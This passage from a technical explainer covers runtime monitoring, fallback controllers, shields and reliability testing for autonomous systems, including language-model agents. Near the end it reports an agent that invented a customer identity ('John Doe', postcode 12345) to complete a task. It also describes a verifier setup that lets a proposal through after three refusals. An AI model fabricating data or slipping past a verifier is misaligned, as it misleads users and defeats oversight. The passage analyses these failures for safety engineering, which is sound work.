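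The upper limit on *b*⁺ also lets the monitor detect a stuck gauge. If the gauge is stuck at 100, the reading after the first leg will be above 88, and the monitor will raise an alarm.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain why monitoring the safety rule itself isn't enough. When ordinary software breaks a rule, the program can often stop and handle the error. A car that has come too close to another car can't undo the violation, so its monitor has to check an earlier condition, based on stopping distance, and raise an alarm while braking still helps. This condition comes from the safety proof.

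They also prove when a fallback can restore safety. If the controller chooses a bad command, the fallback can replace it before it reaches the motors, and the proof still applies. An unexpected physical effect is harder to handle because it has already happened when the monitor detects it. The theorem for this case assumes that the fallback acts from the start of the deviation. In the table's second row, the drone had already used the extra energy on the leg from A to B by the time it landed. Checking every minute instead of every leg would reduce this loss.

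Sensor error makes the condition stricter. Suppose each gauge reading may be off by up to one unit. If the gauge shows 100 before the first leg and 78 after it, the drone may have used between 20 and 24 units. Since 24 exceeds the limit of 22.8, the readings are no longer enough to show that the flight fits the model.

A monitor's own code may contain bugs. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs from the model to the executable program, and evaluates the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. For learned controllers, *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* (Mitsch) proposes recording the monitor's safety margins during training and comparing them with the margins in operation. A difference could indicate that the robot has entered conditions unlike those in training. The paper sketches this idea but does not test it.

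### Estimating the risk ahead

ProbGuard predicts violations from recorded runs instead of a verified model. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen", and each combination becomes a state. ProbGuard counts how often each state follows another in the recordings and uses the counts to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. In a kitchen example from Wang and colleagues, 31 of 184 steps from the state "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

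During a run, ProbGuard identifies the current state and uses the chain to calculate the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes. A language-model agent either receives a warning in its prompt, which it can ignore, or has to stop.

The researchers tested both responses on simulated household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini:

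| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The warning lowered the unsafe rate from 40.63% to 14.07%, a relative reduction of 65.37%. Dantas and colleagues cite this as the reduction in unsafe actions, but it probably counts tasks, because without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%. The researchers recorded 30 runs of each task to build its Markov chain, so the result doesn't show how well ProbGuard would work on a task without recordings.

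Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. ProbGuard predicts further ahead, but the experiments don't establish a guarantee for its predictions. Wang and colleagues calculate that a formal bound on the error would require between 530 and 100,000 recordings per household task.

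ProbGuard was also tested in Apollo, a driving simulator whose planner doesn't use a language model. It warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. The table gives the average warning time in seconds for four of them, and the rate of false alarms on safe runs.

| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop for a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
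| Avoid a collision, left turn | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Avoid a collision, another scenario | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| *False alarms on safe runs* | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe run. The setting without false alarms gave only a hundredth of a second's warning in the red-light scenario, less than the tenth of a second ProbGuard's calculation takes. The 0% false-alarm rate is also weak evidence, because the safe runs came from just six scenarios.

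A Markov chain also leaves out how the system reached its current state. If the drone's states record only its position and whether the battery is above 50 units, a drone at B with 51 is in the same state as one with 90, so both get the same risk estimate.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* adds a statistical guarantee to almost any predictor. Suppose a program predicts the drone's battery level on landing. The operator makes 19 test flights and records how far the actual level fell short of each prediction. For an error rate α of 10%, the method takes the *k*-th smallest of these *n* shortfalls, where

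*k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉ = ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 18th smallest shortfall is 6 units, the next flight will fall short by at most 6 with a probability of at least 90%. A monitor can then accept a predicted landing at 28 units, but should raise an alarm at 24, because the drone might land with only 18.

This guarantee holds however the errors are distributed, provided that the new flight and the test flights are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If the operator made the test flights in summer and the drone now flies in winter storms, the 90% guarantee no longer applies. Replacing the planner can also invalidate the guarantee, just as it can invalidate a gate's calibrated range of states.

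Even when the guarantee applies, it holds only on average. If one day in five is windy, the limit could hold on 98% of calm days and only 58% of windy ones, which still averages 90%.

### Robust Markov models

Another way to deal with limited data is to give each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor that has to infer the true state from noisy readings. The ranges start out almost as wide as possible and narrow as recordings accumulate. The monitor reports the highest risk that is possible within these ranges. For example, if the data suggest that a corridor closes on between 5% and 30% of flights, the monitor assumes whichever value in that range makes the current situation most dangerous.

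This estimate is provably never lower than that of an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities, as long as those probabilities lie within the ranges and the model has the right states. To use recordings efficiently, the learning program collects more of them in situations where the highest and lowest possible risks are still far apart.

On a benchmark in which one robot observes another to avoid a collision, a Markov model with a single value for each probability underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs. The model with probability ranges overestimated it in almost every run. The conformal monitor was much less accurate, which the researchers attribute to its design for systems without random behaviour.

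The model with ranges is more cautious, but it takes more computing time. On a version of the robot benchmark with 2,161 states, it needed 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the model with single probabilities. It also didn't scale well. On an airport-landing benchmark with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal ones, and learning for the largest benchmark, with 21,520 states, didn't finish within 12 hours.

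### Rules about camera images

A sensor can measure the battery level for a rule such as "the battery is at least 20", but no sensor directly measures whether a robot is holding a cup. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines such facts by comparison with reference images. A trained network converts each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. A fact counts as true if the current embedding is within a set distance of a reference embedding, and temporal operators apply to these facts as usual.

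In one example, a robot arm must not be holding an object. The reference images show an empty gripper, and the distance limit is 0.409. Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin shrinks from 0.082 to 0.006 over the first three frames and becomes negative in the fourth, when the arm grasps the object.

The choice of limit determines which errors the monitor makes. In a simple navigation test, a monitor with a limit that balanced missed and false detections detected 83% of the moments when the robot was at its goal, and 87% of its detections were correct. With a limit from conformal prediction, the monitor detected 93% of those moments, but only 79% of its detections were correct.

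The method achieved an average F1 score of 0.81 on real recordings of robot arms, while Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, achieved 0.39. This comparison is weak evidence about larger and newer vision-language models. The method identified the order of the task's phases correctly in four of five recordings and failed in the one where the phases looked alike.

For the drone, an engineer could compare each new photo with earlier photos of the same site. This would detect a blank image that the camera reported as a success, but it might also reject a good photo taken in fog.

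### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a hazard is present in one of every 10,000 steps. A monitor detects 99% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe steps. In a million steps, the numbers are:

| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 100 | 99 |
| No hazard | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. A mission with 1,000 steps would have about ten false alarms.

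Better detection can't fix this, because detecting every hazard would add only one real alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 independent safe steps without a false alarm.

The monitor could also wait for two alarms in a row. If the errors were independent and the hazard lasted for both steps, it would still detect 98% of hazards, and about half of its alarms would be real. But successive errors are rarely independent. For example, a gust that disturbs one reading usually disturbs the next. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the response.

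### Delays, missing events and shared sensors

A monitor needs time to take a reading, evaluate it and trigger a response. Suppose the drone's gauge reports once a minute, the response takes another minute, and the drone uses up to three units a minute. The battery may fall by six units before the response is complete. At B, where the drone needs 35 units to fly straight home within the battery rule, the monitor would have to raise the alarm at 41 units.

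Events can also go missing. If the event "photographed C" gets lost, the monitor will wrongly report at the end that the drone broke the photo rule. A lost battery reading can hide a real violation. If the drone lands with 16 units and the next reading arrives after it has recharged, the log contains no reading below 20. Numbering the events lets the monitor detect the gap. It can then track every automaton state that the missing event might have led to, and report a verdict only if it is the same for all of them.

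The monitor may also depend on the same sensors as the planner. In the driving tests, ProbGuard used the output of Apollo's own perception software. If that software misses a pedestrian, the planner keeps the car moving and ProbGuard calculates a low risk.

The drone's consumption check detects a stuck battery gauge, but not one that always reads ten units too high, because subtracting one reading from another cancels the error. The drone could land with 16 units while the gauge shows 26, and the planner, the gate and all the monitors would treat the flight as safe. Detecting this error requires a separate measurement, such as the battery's voltage.

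## What the system does after a refusal or an alarm

After a gate refuses an action or a monitor raises an alarm, the system still has to do something, so blocking an action is safe only if a safe alternative remains. In an earlier example, a gate that tested only the next battery level left the drone stranded at C.

Engineers therefore choose the alternative in advance and design the system so that it never gives that alternative up.

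### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed in the 1990s so that they could safely upgrade control software while it was running. It has three parts:

- The *advanced controller* performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. Here it is the learned planner together with its executor.
- The *fallback controller* is simpler and comes with a proof that it keeps the system safe, often at the cost of performance.
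- The *decision module* applies a switching rule that determines which controller is in charge.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback needs only a simple, verified way to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It doesn't have to do the advanced controller's job. The drone's fallback, for instance, never has to take a photo, so it is much easier to verify than the planner.

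The safety proof is about *recoverable states*. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as states that satisfy every safety rule and from which the fallback will always keep the system in recoverable states. An engineer has to prove three things:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. If the decision module allows an action, the system stays in recoverable states until the next decision, even under the worst conditions the model allows.
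3. From any recoverable state, the fallback keeps the system in recoverable states.

It follows by induction that the system never leaves the recoverable states, whichever controller is in charge and however poorly the advanced controller performs.

The switch has to happen before the system reaches the edge of the recoverable region, because the system keeps moving between decisions. A common method is to shrink the region by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between decisions. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with a decision every tenth of a second needs an extra margin of 1.5 metres.

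Calculating the recoverable states is usually the hard part. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how engineers can find an ellipsoid of recoverable states for some simple fallback controllers. The ellipsoid contains every state *x* for which *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, where *P* is a matrix that they calculate along with the controller. The decision module can then test a state by checking this inequality.

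A robot among people or a car in traffic has no such formula. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes systems that do part of the calculation during operation, which takes more computing power. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace the advance proof of the fallback. The decision module allows a command only if it has just verified a sequence of fallback commands that could follow. If that check fails, the system uses the last sequence that passed. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

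The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If the fallback runs on the same computer as the advanced controller and the operating system crashes, the fallback stops too. So the engineer also has to show that the fallback will have working sensors, power and enough time to act.

### The drone's switching rule

Suppose each flight may use up to 1.5 times the energy in the model, each photo uses exactly 2 units, and the fallback is to fly straight home. The flight home from A or B uses up to 22.5 units, so a state there is recoverable if the drone has at least 42.5 units. The flight from C uses up to 30 units, so the drone needs at least 50 units there.

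The drone has just photographed A, and the plan is to continue to B. It needs enough energy for the following:

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Fly from A to B | 30 |
| Photograph B | 2 |
| Fly from B to base | 22.5 |
| Minimum on landing | 20 |
| **Total** | **74.5** |

With 75.5 units, the drone continues, and it will land with at least 21. With 74 units, it returns to base, because the trip to B could leave it with 19.5.

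If the gauge may be off by five units, only a reading of at least 79.5 guarantees that the drone has 74.5. As with the gate, this margin causes some unnecessary returns.

A drone that leaves with a full battery and uses 1.5 times the predicted energy has 75.5 units at this point. If an accurate gauge shows 74, an assumption must already be wrong. For example, the drone may have used 24 units on the first leg, which is 1.6 times the prediction.

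The fallback therefore has to work in conditions the model doesn't cover, since those often trigger it. The flight home from A has plenty of margin, because the drone starts with 74 units and could use 3.6 times the predicted energy and still land with 20. If the fallback had no more margin than the plan, a single wrong assumption could make both fail.

The rule also assumes that the corridor from B to base stays open. If it may close during the mission, the fallback from B has to go through A and may use 52.5 units. The drone would then need 104.5 units before leaving A for B, which is more than the battery holds. It would have to visit B on a separate trip.

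### Fallback, shielding and replanning

The system can also respond without handing control to a fallback. A *shield* replaces the unsafe action with a permitted one and leaves the planner in charge of the next step. In *replanning*, the planner receives the reason for the refusal and proposes a new plan, which must pass a new check.

Suppose the drone is at A with 74 units and the planner proposes the flight and photo at B:

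| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | The drone flies home, and the planner regains control after the recharge | It interrupts the mission even when a small correction would be enough |
| Shield | The drone carries out a permitted action, and the planner then proposes the next one | A series of safe actions may achieve nothing |
| Replanning | The planner proposes going home, recharging, and visiting B and C on separate trips | It takes time and may not produce a valid plan |

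A shield that checks the flight and the photo separately can allow a safe trip that achieves nothing. In the worst case, the drone reaches B with 44 units, which is more than the 42.5 it needs there, so the shield allows the flight. But the photo would leave only 42 units, so the shield refuses it and the drone flies home without a picture of B. The 74.5-unit rule avoids this wasted trip because it treats the flight and the photo as one step.

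The responses work well together. For example, the drone can start flying home under the fallback while the planner searches for a new plan, and it can continue home if the planner finds none.

### A shield for a walking robot

In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez built a shield for a simulated four-legged robot that takes commands in ordinary language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates each command into 17 bits that specify the robot's gait, speed, turning direction and posture. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings and the battery level. The shield enforces temporal-logic rules such as "never gallop on a steep slope" and "keep the speed at 3 or below on slippery ground".

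Rodríguez and Sánchez build the shield before the robot starts, using a method called *reactive synthesis*. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the conditions at each step and the system chooses an action. A program searches for a strategy that keeps every rule whatever the environment does within stated assumptions. If one exists, the program converts it into a state machine, which changes a proposed action only when necessary to keep the rules. If none exists, the engineer has to relax a rule or make a stronger assumption about the environment.

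The state machine also records relevant history, so it can enforce rules such as "stop if the robot has been slipping for several steps".

The researchers tested four kinds of robot in 120 simulated runs each. Every run had 1,000 steps and represented 20 seconds.

| Source of commands | Violations without the shield | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
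| The same planner, given explanations of the corrections | 356 | 0 |

Another language model generated the explanations. In longer runs, they reduced the average number of repeated unsafe proposals from 42 to 17. The planner still made unsafe proposals, so the shield remained necessary.

As with SOTERIA, the zeros are expected, because the shield enforces the same rules whose violations the evaluation counts. The simulator also satisfies at least one of the paper's example assumptions, that the slope changes by at most two levels per step. A real robot may violate that assumption when it steps off a kerb. The researchers have not yet tested the shield on hardware.

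The shield slowed the robots by about a third on average when commands were vague or playful, such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo". Its calculation took only about 0.1 milliseconds of the 20 available per step. The paper gives an average of 3.6 milliseconds for each translation by Claude, but language models of this kind normally take much longer to respond, so a real robot probably couldn't translate a new command at every step.

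### Driving only where a fail-safe manoeuvre follows

For a car in traffic, a manoeuvre that is safe now may be unsafe a second later. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) presents a system that checks each intended motion and provides a fallback for critical situations. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, explain how this kind of system works. The car may carry out a motion only if a verified fail-safe manoeuvre follows it. In each planning cycle:

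1. Any planner, including a learned one, proposes a motion. It usually assumes that other road users will do the most likely thing.
2. The verifier calculates every position that the other road users could legally reach.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed motion from which the car could still avoid a collision.
4. It calculates a braking or swerving manoeuvre from that point that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.
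5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the motion up to that point, with the manoeuvre ready. Otherwise, it continues with the motion and manoeuvre from the previous cycle.

The proof is again by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In each cycle after that, it follows either a newly verified motion or the rest of one verified earlier, so it always has a safe way to continue.

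The last point for braking depends on the distance to the vehicle in front. If that vehicle can brake at least as hard as the car, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*_b²/(2*a*_b) + *vδ*

where *v* is the car's speed, *a* is its maximum braking rate, and *δ* is its reaction time. The symbols *v*_b and *a*_b stand for the speed and maximum braking rate of the vehicle in front. For a stationary obstacle, the middle term is zero. A car that travels at 10 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and reacts in 0.3 seconds needs 12.5 + 3 = 15.5 metres.

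Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in its lane. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second before the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that had cut in, because swerving could begin later than braking.

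The researchers also tested how often the system would interfere in ordinary traffic. They ran the verifier on recordings of a person driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times. On the drive with the most interventions, it found no new fail-safe manoeuvre in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%). About half of these interventions were justified, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. Most of the unjustified ones occurred because the prediction did not include right-of-way rules. The longest of them would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%.

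The guarantee, called *legal safety*, is that the car won't cause an accident as long as everyone else follows the traffic rules. Another driver who runs a red light could still hit it. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

### Keeping the mission possible

A vehicle can avoid every collision and still fail its mission, so the monitor described in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) checks both safety and whether the mission can still be completed. It simulates each high-level command several steps ahead. It rejects the command if it predicts unsafe driving, or if the vehicle could no longer reach its checkpoints without exceeding its fuel budget or entering a restricted area. A fallback controller then slows the vehicle and follows the lane.

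They tested this in a driving simulator by adding faults to a rule-based planner's commands, with 108 runs per method. The mission success rate was 44% both without runtime assurance and with a Simplex system that checked only driving safety. With the mission-level monitor, it was 73%. Success rose from 52% with a one-step prediction to 72% with four steps, but longer predictions added almost nothing.

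Tsai and Hariri then examined 30 missions that failed even with their monitor. The fallback had taken over in all 30, and in 24 of them the vehicle also broke a driving-safety limit. The fallback was a cautious driving strategy without a proven set of recoverable states, so nothing guaranteed that the monitor would switch to it in time. The researchers recommend stronger recovery control and replanning.

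The 73% figure may not apply to other faults. The researchers tested skipped checkpoints, restricted areas and exhausted budgets, which are the faults the monitor checks for.

### Language-model agents after a refusal

Software agents rarely have a fallback in the Simplex sense. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that systems built on foundation models, such as language models, increasingly have several layers of safety checks but typically lack verified fallbacks and formal rules for switching to them. Instead, a verifier usually blocks the action, returns the reason and lets the agent try again.

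Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied how well this works. They tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In the version with the strictest checks, the same language model planned, acted and verified each action against the company's policy. These were the results, averaged over three runs:

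| Model | Domain | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Airline | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Retail | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Few tasks ended both successfully and safely, although the verifier blocked up to 94.1% of the actions that broke the policy. Adding planning and verification doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models processed.

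Sah and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the agents' inability to recover after a refusal. They report recovery rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near zero on retail tasks. The lower figure is very uncertain because it rests on only three cases. For the same model and domain, they also report a recovery rate of 17.4% based on a different count of refusals.

Another possible explanation is that the verifier let through the most common kind of violation, in which case better recovery would not have helped. Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks involved invented customer or order details. In one run without a verifier, a customer hesitated to share personal information, and the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, found an account, and completed the task. The researchers counted this as a violation in their audit, but the verifier's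 prompt requires it to approve every search for a customer's identity.

Sah and colleagues propose that a program check whether each identifier came from an earlier tool result. The program would also have to accept details the customer supplied, or the agent could never look anyone up.

The study covers two fairly small models, and no independent group appears to have replicated it. In the SOTERIA experiment, by contrast, blocked agents had a plan to consult, and checking each call raised their success rate.

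### Repeated switching and deadlock

A system near its switching threshold may switch repeatedly between controllers, which engineers call *chattering*. Suppose the drone's gauge alternates between 74 and 75 units at A. With a single threshold of 74.5, the drone would start for home, turn back towards B, then start for home again. Each change of direction uses energy that the rule did not allow for.

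The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the planner. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the switch back only when the system is safe and stable. A suitable condition for the drone would be that it has landed at base and recharged.

Even then, the planner might propose the same trip again. The drone would fly to A, turn back, recharge and repeat the cycle forever. It would never photograph B, even though it broke no safety rule. To prevent this, the system should pass the measured energy consumption to the planner and the plan validator. If flights use 1.6 times the predicted energy, the validator can reject the combined trip to A and B before take-off and accept a separate trip to each site.

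Several systems can deadlock if they all use waiting as their fallback. If two drones need to pass through a corridor that fits only one, and each waits for the other, neither will ever move. Giving one drone priority solves the problem, and engineers can look for such cases in advance by model-checking the drones together.

Agents can also get stuck on a refusal. In 28 of the runs that Sah and colleagues studied, the verifier refused three attempts in a row for the same reason. The system then let the last proposal through so that the conversation could continue. Unlike a fallback, this allows an action that the verifier has just judged unsafe. It also brought almost no benefit, because the researchers lost only one successful task when they counted these runs as failures.

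### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good fallback for many robots, but not for an aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter jets from flying into the ground. Its fallback rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so Pek and Althoff's fail-safe manoeuvres can end in a standstill only in suitable places. The drone can hover only for a while, so "hover until the planner responds" needs a time limit after which the drone flies home.

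Software agents can also stop at a bad moment. Suppose an agent changes a customer's flight by cancelling the old booking and then making a new one. If a gate allows the cancellation but refuses the new booking, the customer has no seat. The agent could reserve the new seat before it cancels the old one, or the gate could check both calls before allowing either. A database can often undo an unfinished change, but nobody can undo an email once someone has read it, so the gate has to check everything the email depends on before the agent sends it.

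## Testing the planner, the checks and the whole system

A proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out, and the real product may differ from that description. For the drone, this leaves four questions to testing:

- **Does the model fit the world?** Test flights show how much energy each leg really uses and how much this varies.
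- **Do the rules express what the operator meant?** Example runs can expose a wrong formula, as described earlier, and so can people who watch missions that pass every check.
- **Are the parts connected correctly?** Suppose the gauge reports a percentage of what a worn battery can hold, and the gate treats the number as units. If the battery holds 85 units, a reading of 50 means 42.5. The gauge and the gate both work as designed, but the gate overestimates the charge.
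- **How often does the system need its fallback?** A drone with a perfect fallback may still turn back so often that it rarely finishes a mission.

Testing the language model alone can't answer these questions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that a model's strong benchmark results don't establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

### How many failure-free missions are enough?

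Suppose every mission has the same probability *p* of breaking a rule, and the missions are independent. The probability that *n* missions all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, an engineer finds the value at which *n* successes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

After *n* missions without a failure, the limit is therefore about 3/*n*.

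| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free missions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

At 20 missions a day, three million missions would take more than 400 years. If one mission failed, the operator would need about 4.7 million missions in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

The same calculation applies to cars. According to engineering.com's *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

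Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

Finding and fixing faults during testing also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time between failures was 289 time units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. The second estimate was less than four times the first, but took almost 12 times as much testing to reach. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the operator can't simply add the missions after a fix to the count from before it.

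### When the calculation doesn't apply

The 3/*n* limit depends on four assumptions.

The test missions must be *representative*, meaning that wind, requests, closures and battery wear occur as often as they will in service. For example, three thousand flights in summer don't support a claim about how the system performs in winter.

The missions must also be independent. Three thousand simulations that use the same weather recording may provide little more evidence than one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that doubts about independence can eventually lower an assessor's confidence even as failure-free tests accumulate, because a very long run of successes could mean either that the software is reliable or that the tests keep repeating each other.

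The test team must notice every failure. If the faulty gauge hides a landing at 16 units, the team will count a violation as a success.

Finally, the system must stay the same, because if the operator replaces the language model, the old missions are no longer a sample of what the new system does. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines how much evidence carries over between versions of a self-driving car. Failure-free miles with version A count in full for version B only if the assessor is certain that B is at least as safe. In one case, the assessor was 80% confident that B was safer. A's 69 million miles without a death were enough to support the safety claim for A, but B still needed 170 million miles of its own. The assessor had started with some direct confidence in A's engineering, but the argument for B relied on the weaker belief that it was probably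 safer than A.

Evidence from an earlier context can still save some testing in a new one. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle moves from an area where 14% of scenarios are difficult to one where 9% are. In this example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area replace about 120 in the new one.

Replacing the planner in a system with a gate and a fallback doesn't invalidate the proofs about those parts, but it may change how often the system relies on them. Suppose the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. If the old planner triggers it on one mission in 100, the fallback fails on one mission in 100,000. A new planner that triggers it on one mission in ten raises the failure rate to one mission in 10,000, even if the situations are no harder for the fallback to handle.

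Operators can limit the risk while they collect evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a vehicle enters service in stages and safe operation in each stage supports the next. The drone might start by flying over empty fields.

### A tested planner and a checker that may be perfect

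Testing alone can't practically support a claim of one failure in a million missions, but adding a very simple second component to a tested one can support stronger claims than testing the first alone. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) developed this argument from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main shutdown system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

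Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary components can badly underestimate how often both fail. Suppose 1% of missions take place in a storm, and each component fails on 10% of those missions and never otherwise. Each has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the rates gives 1 in a million. But if their failures within storms are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all missions, or 1 in 10,000. The true rate is 100 times higher than the estimate because both components fail only in storms.

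Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by using a different kind of probability for the checker. Let *p*_A be the probability that the planner produces something unsafe on a mission. Let *p*_B be the probability that the checker is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would miss a safety violation. The argument is short:

1. An unsafe action runs only if the planner proposes one and the checker misses it.
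2. A perfect checker never misses one, so the checker must be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect checker misses every unsafe proposal.
4. Whether the checker has a flaw was settled when its developers built it, so knowing that it has one reveals nothing about whether the planner will fail on this particular mission. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The result is

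P(unsafe action runs) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

If the planner fails on 1 mission in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the checker is imperfect, the probability that the whole system fails on a mission is at most 1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system to support that figure would take about 300,000 failure-free missions, while supporting the planner's figure alone would take only about 3,000.

The engineer won't know either number exactly. Suppose she is 95% confident that the planner's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 90% confident that the checker's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 100. Her doubts of 5% and 10% add up to at most 15%, so she can be at least 85% confident in the combined limit.

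The planner's rate also has to include retries. If each plan independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe and the planner submits eight, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 1 in 125.

Few checkers can support a claim of possible perfection. A small plan validator with a machine-checked proof plausibly could, but a language model that judges plans could not, because everyone expects it to make some mistakes. If a checker misses even one violation in testing, the claim fails, and Littlewood and Rushby say the checker must then be replaced entirely. They consider probabilities of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for well-verified software, but concede that nobody has much experience in estimating them.

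### What the planner and the checker share

The fourth step fails if one mistake can affect both components. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for shared causes and assume that the system always fails when one is present:

P(unsafe action runs) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

With a *C* of 1 in 100,000, which they base on a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend, the earlier example gives about 2 in 100,000. Cutting the checker's chance of imperfection from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would lower this only to 1.1 in 100,000, because the risk from shared causes would remain.

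For a language-model planner, *C* could be much larger. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the specification is wrong in a way that makes a mission unsafe, the limit can't be lower than 1 in 1,000, however good the checker is. Such an error could easily occur when the same language model writes both the plan and the rules. A shared sensor has a similar effect, as with the earlier battery gauge that reads ten units too high.

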